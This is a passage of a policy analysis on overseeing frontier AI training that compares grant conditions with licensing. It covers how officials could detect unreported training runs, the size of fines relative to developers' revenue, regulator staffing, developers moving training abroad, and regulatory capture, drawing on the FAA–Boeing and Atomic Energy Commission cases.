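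Two law professors at the University of Maryland argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken this law, since some of the users must have lived in the state. Facebook disagreed, and Maryland never took the company to court. Passing the law had cost the state little, partly because it gave no agency the job of looking for violations.

In 2015, federal officials proposed partially extending the Common Rule to cover all clinical trials at institutions that receive federal research money, including privately funded trials. They dropped the proposal from the final rule in 2017.

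### Where the comparison with AI fails

Public money paid for a large share of the work in all four fields except embryo research. NIH was the main funder of recombinant DNA research, so its conditions applied to most of the field as soon as it issued them. Companies came later and hired scientists who had learned the guidelines at universities. In AI, companies build nearly all the leading models. A condition on research grants would first reach researchers who build few of those models, and the habits they learned from it would have to spread to companies that are already far ahead.

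Private biology companies also had reasons to comply that AI developers mostly lack. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, but an American AI developer can sell a model without anyone's approval. Both can be sued, but biology companies knew which guidelines a judge would look at, while courts have no comparably settled standard for training a frontier model safely.

Cambridge and Maryland could act quickly because they had federal standards to copy. The NIH guidelines specified the kind of laboratory each type of experiment needed, and a city inspector could check the doors, filters and records. An AI regulator could borrow good standards for computer security, but it would have to develop most of the tests for dangerous abilities itself.

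A $1,200 permit gives a company little reason to leave town. Delay to a frontier training run could cost a developer far more, which would give it a much stronger reason to fight the rule or train abroad. Cambridge's experience is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would stay.

Licensing is easier for AI in one respect, because there are far fewer organisations to oversee. Canada's agency oversees roughly 1,000 licences, many of them for modest laboratories with little equipment. Only a handful of companies in any country train frontier models. A regulator could assign a full-time team to each company and still have a smaller staff than many city health departments.

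## Detecting and penalising those who do not comply

Even a regulator with a team for every frontier company would have to detect breaches by those companies and find any developers it didn't know about. To enforce a rule, officials must learn of a breach, prove it, and then impose a penalty that outweighs what the developer gained.

### Known recipients and unknown developers

A funder has a list of everyone it pays. If an audit contradicts what a recipient certified, the funder can stop paying.

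Losing federal grants would hurt some developers far more than others. Suppose the university that employs Actor A, the imaginary research group, receives $20 million a year in these grants. If the funder barred it for five years, the maximum under the July 2026 biology policy, the university would lose $100 million. Even if it thought the chance of being caught was only 10%, its expected loss would be $10 million, more than an unapproved experiment is likely to be worth. The same ban would cost Actor B, the company with only private capital, nothing because it takes no grants.

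A licensing authority can audit the developers that apply to it much as a funder audits its grant holders. But it must also look for developers that never apply, which have signed no certificate and agreed to no inspection. Training without permission is itself an offence under a licensing law, so once the authority finds such a developer, it has to prove only that a training run took place and was above the threshold, not that the model was dangerous.

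### Signs of an unreported training run

A developer that wanted to secretly train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips, assuming each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. Somebody would have to sell, house and power the chips, and the developer would have to pay for all this and hire people to run it.

Sellers' records are a good place to start looking for undeclared chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would have governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell, then compare them with the computing clusters that owners had declared. A company that bought 29,000 chips and declared none would stand out. But a sales record shows only who bought the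 chips, and the buyer may resell them or rent them out. American export rules make sellers account for some sales abroad, but not for sales to American companies that keep the chips in the United States.

A developer that rents its chips appears in a cloud company's customer records, which show who is paying and for how much computing. Officials could use these to work out whether a customer had enough for a training run above the threshold. Epoch AI found that five companies own most AI computing power, so there are few companies to check. However, two of the five, Google and Meta, are frontier developers themselves, and a company that trains on its own chips leaves no customer record.

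Electricity use can reveal the largest sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Smaller sites are much harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which is probably too little to reveal a secret data centre. The 29,000 chips would need about 35 megawatts at one site, but less than 6 at each of six linked sites. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so after three years the whole run would need only about 8.5 megawatts. The paper therefore advises governments to track chips instead of data centres.

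A bill proposed by Senator Mark Warner would require some of this information. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would make every data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more report its electricity use annually, and the government would publish the figures. The bill would cover the 35-megawatt site but not the six smaller ones. In July, the law firm thought Congress was unlikely to pass it in its current form this session.

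A site's total electricity use for the year does not show whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, but more frequent meter readings might. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. It caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

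These results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. Each observation lasts five minutes, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, and officials would have to wait for a pattern of alarms. They would also need to know about a data centre before they could install the meter. The method is therefore better for checking a site's declared use than for finding a secret site.

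Company accounts show who can afford a large training run. Anthropic disclosed its finances in 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and had named suppliers including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. A regulator could learn from these disclosures which companies to ask about Anthropic's training, but not whether a particular run had taken place, because Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and does not explain how it divides that pool. Securities law requires such disclosures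 from companies that sell shares to the public, but a laboratory with a few private backers can usually keep its accounts to itself.

Employees may know things that none of these records contain, such as that a manager falsified a test result. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report incidents. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that its sponsors dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, which covered the whole industry and which employees could not sign away. Nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an engineer for using the new channel.

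### The export rule of November 2026

The most detailed duty to check who uses AI computing comes from export law. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent the same chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export.

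Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also applies if a company's parent has its headquarters in one of these places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At the rate assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. A customer cannot easily avoid the rule by renting a few hundred chips in each of several places, because officials add together data centres that share work.

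The rule also applies to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later begins to provide this much computing to a restricted company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The most useful part for investigators is the suppliers' duty to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. The Bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, officials presume that the supplier knew of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

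None of this helps much with domestic developers. The rule depends on a customer's nationality, so it would not require a data centre in Texas to report that Actor B had rented 29,000 chips. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The Bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access but did not get one, and WilmerHale finds it unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule.

### Proving how large a run was

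Records of chips and electricity use can justify an investigation, but officials usually need the developer's own logs to determine how many operations went into one model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, as introduced, does not expressly allow them to inspect a data centre or to demand records from a company that has not registered. The attorney general could sue and obtain documents through the court, but would first need enough evidence to bring a case.

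Breaches would be easier to prove against the largest registered developers, whose independent verification organisations could already see their records, than against a developer that hid its training and had not hired such an organisation.

A licensing law could deal with this by shifting the burden of proof, as the export rule does. If officials showed that a company had enough chips and power for a run above the threshold, the company would have to produce logs of what it had used them for. This would intrude considerably on companies that had done nothing wrong, so the law would need to limit the requirement to very large clusters.

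### What a breach costs

A developer can expect to profit from breaking a rule when *G* is greater than *p* × *F*, where *G* is the gain, *p* is the probability that officials detect and prove the breach, and *F* is the penalty. To remove the expected profit, the penalty has to be at least *G* / *p*. If officials detect and prove one breach in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten times the gain.

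The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for most breaches is $1 million a day. A developer that has just entered the Act's top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over the past 36 months, has earned an average of about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would equal about 22% of its daily revenue. If it had earned the whole $5 billion in the past year, or $13.7 million a day, the fine would equal about 7%.

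Suppose this developer can release a model 30 days sooner by not hiring the assessor that the law requires, and the model brings in $2 million a day. The developer gains $60 million and risks a fine of $30 million, so breaking the law is profitable even if officials are certain to detect it. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected fine is only $15 million, and the actual fine would have to be $120 million to remove the expected profit.

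The leading companies have far more revenue than this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at about $81 billion a year at its current pace, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's near $50 billion. The table compares the bill's maximum daily fines with what different developers earn in a day.

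| Developer | Revenue per day | $10,000 (not registering) | $1 million (most breaches) | $10 million (defying an emergency order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the $50 million revenue line for large developers | $46,000 | 22% | 22 times revenue | 219 times revenue |
| Just above the $5 billion line for very large developers | $4.6 million | 0.2% | 22% | 2.2 times revenue |
| OpenAI | $137 million | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 7% |
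| Anthropic | $222 million | Under 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

Fixed fines could therefore ruin a young company while costing the biggest developers very little. Another of Warner's bills would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for refusing to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. That minimum is about 0.05% of Anthropic's daily revenue, although a court could set a higher fine. A fine based on revenue would work better. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2.4 billion, equal to more than six years of the FRONTIER Act's $1 million daily fine.

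The simple calculation somewhat understates the bill's effect. Officials could charge several violations at once, each with its own daily fine, and the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply. A company as prominent as Anthropic or OpenAI would also struggle to hide a serious breach for long.

Suspension is a much stronger deterrent. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from one model, a 45-day order to stop deploying it would cost about $5 billion. Even a 10% chance of such an order would be an expected loss of $500 million. But under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary can suspend a model only because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that hid a training run without creating such a risk would face only fines and court orders. A licensing authority could have the power to suspend a developer for any serious breach, including lying in its application.

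Criminal penalties fall on the people who decide to break the rules. Under the bill, anyone who deliberately defied an emergency order, or directed someone else to, would risk prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The fine would hardly worry the richest executives. Mint reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares when the company went public. Prison would be a stronger deterrent, because managers can't pass a prison sentence on to their company. But prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was deliberate, and the criminal penalty would not cover a developer that merely failed to register or report.

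### The regulator's budget and staff

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the most relevant expertise of any American body. It evaluates models and develops standards, but it cannot penalise anyone.

CAISI has about $15 million a year, some of it from a temporary loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A limited version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million that the president requested for the 2027 financial year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Both organisations are arguing for a bigger centre, so their estimates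 may be too high. But IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on such work as Britain does.

IFP's $84 million covers testing, standards and monitoring, so investigators and lawyers would cost extra. Even so, the sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend. CAISI's annual budget would cover Anthropic's computing bill for about seven hours at the early 2026 rate.

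A national government could easily afford a small team for each developer. IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so ten for each of five leading developers would cost about $17.5 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole budget. Licence fees could also pay for the teams, as clinics' fees pay for most of the work of Britain's embryo regulator. The FRONTIER Act's fees, though, would cover only the cost of running its register.

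Recruiting staff may be harder than securing funding. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute notes in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 in its estimate and thinks senior researchers would need more than the normal federal maximum. Funding agencies would need fewer new staff because they already employ people to check grants and contracts, but most of those people could not judge whether a training run was safe.

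### Moving abroad

A developer can avoid a funding condition by turning down public money, but a licence requirement gives it a reason to train its models in another country.

Moving the chips would not free B from American law if it still wanted American customers. A licensing law could, like the FRONTIER Act, cover any developer that does business in the country, wherever it trains its models. The government could then keep B's models off the American market until B complied. This is powerful leverage over a company that depends on American sales, but it is much weaker against Actor E, the foreign company that gives its weights away, and does not help with a developer that keeps its model for itself.

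The supply of chips provides a second form of leverage. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think restricted buyers are especially likely to obtain them. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that this requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the supplier sends monthly reports. If B built a data centre in Singapore, its supplier would only have to report the shipments, but would need a licence if B also moved its headquarters there. The rule therefore discourages B from becoming a foreign company, but not from training abroad.

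Washington can also pressure the host country. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may respond with measures such as import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion of the new rule. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make a large training run easier to notice.

This leverage depends on steady policy and a lack of good alternatives to American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Chinese developers are still short of chips, but if Huawei eventually makes enough of them, the threat to withhold American ones will lose much of its force.

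American developers have never needed a licence to train, so there is no direct evidence of how many would leave if one were required. Their existing contracts would make a quick exit expensive. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, and it would probably have to pay for much of that capacity even if it didn't use it. But suppliers such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also have data centres in other countries, so a developer might be able to move some of its training abroad without changing suppliers.

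## Regulatory capture under each approach

A developer that dislikes a rule can try to change it or influence the people who apply it, instead of breaking it or moving abroad. Regulatory capture occurs when this influence shifts regulation towards the interests of the regulated companies, or of another narrow group, and away from the public's.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who described regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Nearly every law would count as captured under that definition, because interest groups lobby on nearly all of them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy must harm the public interest and industry's influence must be the cause. By this definition, a regulator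 is not captured if a company persuades it to drop a useless safety test, or if it misses a dangerous model only because it is short of staff.

The stricter test is better, but applying it requires people to agree on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and collected 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty.

### How companies gain influence

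In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot, such as keeping out competitors. A rule that protects five companies may be worth a billion dollars to each of them and cost each customer only a few dollars a year, so the companies hire lobbyists and the customers hardly notice.

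The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that rules protecting some businesses from competition do best when they also have sincere supporters. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, a campaigner who fears a catastrophe and a company that fears new rivals could both support a licence to train. But opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance. A civil libertarian may oppose licensing on principle while a developer opposes it to save money.

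Lobbying is the most visible route to influence. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

Regulators also need information that companies hold. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that their incentives differ from the public's. If both assumptions are right, a regulator has to learn about these practices from companies that have a reason to mislead it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing on cryptocurrency where a company's experts, who had once been senior officials, mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. Staff without technical training would have struggled to tell the two apart.

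Those experts also show how people carry contacts and habits of thought between government and industry. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists a former senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich among the company's lobbyists, and one of Heinrich's bills among those the company lobbied on. That bill, the CREATE AI Act, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, so the lobbying concerned public money rather than a licence. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such career moves have mattered in AI so far. Several expected them to matter more once there are rules to interpret, because companies that must follow the rules will highly value the people who wrote them.

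Finally, a company can gain from a rule without influencing anyone, if the rule costs its smaller rivals more than it costs the company. Much of the suspicion of licensing comes from this possibility.

### The case that licensing invites capture

OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed licensing in May 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar request soon after, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes. Many critics saw this as the leading company and its main investor asking the government to keep competitors out.

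Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this criticism that June in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this concentration would create new dangers. An attacker who finds a flaw in a model can exploit every product that depends on it, and there may be thousands. If several employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job with any of them. A few companies would also decide what millions of users could discuss with a chatbot. The licence holders would gain political influence too, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

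Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that a licence would be nearly unenforceable because training was becoming so cheap. This is hard to reconcile with their worry about concentration, since an unenforceable rule should not keep many competitors out. Both could be true if start-ups obeyed the rule and malicious developers ignored it. But frontier training has become far more expensive since 2023, and its cost now excludes most newcomers before any licence could.

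In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and judged licensing especially prone to capture. They cite research finding that states are more likely to license health-care occupations where doctors' groups spend more on lobbying. They also point to medicines, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market was about $1.1 billion, and to high-risk medical devices, where new products met serious competition only from established companies.

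These comparisons show that licensing can protect incumbents, but not how much a licence to train AI would protect them. Part of the $1.1 billion pays for research that a careful drug company would do even if no law required it. Doctors who lobby for licensing want to keep out thousands of potential competitors who could work for less, while very few organisations could afford to compete at the AI frontier. Guha and colleagues also report that licensing improved the quality of some health services, so even a rule that suits incumbents may be worth having.

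According to the same paper, much of what the public knows about large models, including their faults, comes from researchers who study open ones. If a licensing rule meant to improve oversight made open models rarer, officials would depend more on developers' own accounts, which would worsen capture through information.

### High thresholds and missing rules

The usual reply to the charge that oversight protects incumbents is to set the threshold high, so that a start-up training small models would never deal with the regulator. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that worries about barriers to entry did not apply to training runs costing a billion dollars.

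A high threshold protects companies that stay below it, but not a company that is trying to cross it. Suppose an application for a training licence costs $20 million to prepare. That is 0.2% of a year's spending for an established developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% of the money raised by a challenger with $200 million for its first large run. Delay is probably also worse for the challenger, because the established developer can sell its existing models while it waits and the challenger may have nothing to sell. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue and processing first applications quickly.

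Companies can also lobby over the threshold. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by pushing for higher compute thresholds and a wider exemption for open-source models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so companies would have reason to keep lobbying for higher ones for years after the law passed.

The more important reply is that industry may prefer no rule at all. Most of the experts interviewed feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. The sample was small and not random, it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews took place in early 2024. But the experts came from Congress, universities and think tanks with different politics, and they described the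 companies' behaviour similarly. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that warn of capture to defeat regulation. A venture capital firm that says licensing would help OpenAI may be right, but it also invests in companies that licensing could delay.

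*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator on other grounds. It finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and it sees a greater risk of capture by groups outside the industry. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, and their organisations could press a powerful regulator to slow it down. This is a serious objection to an agency that decides how people may use AI. It has less force against a narrow licence that covers only the security of model weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests, since groups such as teachers' unions would gain little from influencing either.

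Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. But Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, see the companies' control of regulation as a serious threat to the rule of law.

### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's requests have changed considerably since 2023. In March 2025 it proposed that companies be excused from binding state rules on frontier security if they submitted their models to a voluntary federal review. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg that part of the incentive should be not having to "go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

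OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and accepts compulsory federal evaluation. It proposes a federal law that would build on the state laws and replace them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI also supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill.

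Anthropic's draft bill would also override certain state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls this a contradiction, because in June Anthropic said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The two positions conflict only if the draft, with its narrow emergency power, does not count as a strong law.

Anthropic would let the government block some releases and OpenAI would not, but neither proposes a licence to train. This counts against the simple theory that leading developers want a licence to keep out competitors. Their positions would make sense if the delays from licensing would hurt them more than the protection from competitors would help. It also means that Congress has heard little from the best-informed companies in favour of controlling training directly.

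The industry has funded both sides of the argument. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

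When the industry is divided, it is harder to argue that a single interest has captured the state. But when developers and their investors pay for much of both campaigns, politicians may come to see the choice as between two companies' plans, and people with no stake in either company will struggle to get a third option considered.

### Private assessors or a government agency

The sharpest dispute in Congress is over who should examine the models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire government-licensed private assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to examine the models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most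 powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

Gottheimer says that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for the private model, replies that AI changes faster than any law. Under that model, competing assessors could improve their methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of one whose work turned out badly. Fathom also wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

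Private assessors have a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies were officially recognised and competed with one another, but neither safeguard made their grades reliable. Competition may even have made them less reliable, because the banks wanted high grades.

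An AI assessor would have even fewer customers. If it had two clients and each paid half its fees, a harsh report could cost it half its income. Guha and colleagues describe a common standard of independence under which an auditor may take audit fees from a company but no other payment. That would stop an assessor from also selling consulting to a developer it audits, but it would not remove the fear of losing the audit. Assessors can also come to share a developer's outlook without being paid to, and one person Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that AI auditors already speak at the same events as the companies.

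In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) thinks that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be both faster and more independent than a new private market for assessments. Khan also compares compulsory audits to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier. A public agency could assess newcomers for free.

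But an agency can be captured too. OpenAI's proposal would have the government's testing centre work with developers, among others, on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and would bring industry researchers into government temporarily. Both ideas would give the centre expertise it badly needs. They would also let the companies help design the tests they have to pass, and put officials under the supervision of people who expect to return to those companies. On balance, because there are so few developers to examine, the government should at least be able to carry out its own tests, even if private assessors do most of the routine work.

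### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

A short-staffed AI regulator would probably let developers' employees do some of its checking, as the FAA does with aircraft manufacturers. The FAA, which Amodei and *Certified Safe* take as a model, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company itself chose most of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of around 45 supervised them.

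The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it rising too steeply. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The final version could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that employees had deceived the FAA about the software.

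In September 2020, the House transportation committee concluded in its investigation that the FAA had delegated too much and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Later in 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work.

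The FAA had the power to refuse Boeing approval, but it no longer knew enough about the aircraft to use that power well, so requiring a licence did not by itself prevent capture. A regulator of AI training would face the same danger when a developer changed a model after the regulator had examined it, and developers change their models far more often than aircraft makers change their designs. The licence would have to require a new report after each significant change, and the regulator would need enough engineers of its own to understand the report.

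American airlines became much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so the two crashes don't settle whether delegation works. An agency that tried to check everything itself might have missed other faults. But aviation had a long record of accidents, which made it easier to specify what the employees should check. An AI developer's staff would have much more room to decide that a worrying result was acceptable.

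### Agencies that promote the work they police

Companies have less reason to capture the rules when oversight covers only developers that take public money. A developer that dislikes the conditions on a grant can turn it down, and those conditions cannot keep its competitors out of the market. Companies are more likely to lobby for the money itself, which Stigler put first among the things an industry may want from the state.

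Procurement rules are an exception. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would favour companies that already have a relationship with the evaluators, and a newcomer could not sell to the government while it waited for an evaluation.

The greater danger under funding-based oversight is that the agency wants the research to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known example. A 1954 law made it responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing the reactors, and it paid for much of the research on reactor safety. In the early 1970s it held long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if the normal supply fails. Several of its own experts, and scientists at laboratories it funded, said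 they doubted its standards were strict enough.

In October 1974, Congress passed a law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission. The following January, one new agency took over its research and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over its licensing. The old commission had issued both grants and licences, so its history does not favour either approach. A licensing authority can have the same conflict of interest as a funder if a legislature also has it fund the work, but a funder nearly always has the conflict, because it exists to support the work.

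The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict of interest under the FRONTIER Act. It promotes American exports, including AI, and it would also license the private assessors and decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. The Pentagon's conflict is stronger because it wants the most capable models for its own use.

Separating the two jobs may make the safety regulator too cautious, because people blame it for accidents and rarely thank it for useful inventions. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised construction of new power reactors for the first time since 1978. Its caution was only part of the reason for the gap, because electricity companies ordered almost no reactors during those years.

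Funders' review panels create a second conflict of interest. The scientists who know enough to judge a proposal usually hold grants from the same funder or hope to get one. A reviewer who blocks a colleague's project this year may have a proposal judged by that colleague next year. Reviewers may also be too hard on rivals. The Stanford ethics panel, whose members came from the same university as the applicants, eventually supported all 41 projects. The researchers may have fixed the problems, or professors may be reluctant to stop one another's work. The published results don't show which.

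For AI, a funder would have even fewer experts to choose from, because most people who understand frontier training work for frontier developers, have worked for them, or use their computers. A panel could include specialists in computer security, statistics or accident investigation, who would depend less on approval from people in the field.

### Politicians who reward and punish

Capture by companies is a different danger from control by politicians, such as a president using a safety rule to punish a critic. The strongest protection against capture by companies is an official with the power to say no to them, but that power can make political control worse.

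An old example of a threat to licences comes from television. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was reporting on the Watergate burglary, President Nixon said on tape that the newspaper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, several groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of the Post company's Florida stations. The company kept the licences but had to pay for a long legal defence, and its share price fell sharply.

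Grants are just as open to abuse. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard University after the university refused a list of demands about its admissions, hiring and governance. Much of the money was for medical research unrelated to the dispute. That September a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard for its speech, and the government appealed.

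Anthropic came under government pressure both as a supplier and as a developer in 2026. The Pentagon cut it off as a supplier in February, and the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. No court has found that the restriction was a reprisal, but a company that had just lost its government business for disagreeing with officials would have had reason to wonder whether it was.

A politician's power to threaten a company depends on what the company stands to lose. Actor B, the hypothetical developer with only private capital, has no grant to cancel, but under a licensing law an official could stop its main activity. However, American law generally protects an existing licence better than a grant that a company hopes to receive. The government usually has to give a licence holder notice and a hearing before revoking the licence, while an applicant refused a discretionary grant often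 cannot prove why.

### Safeguards

The safeguard with the best evidence is changing who pays the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new system made them about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

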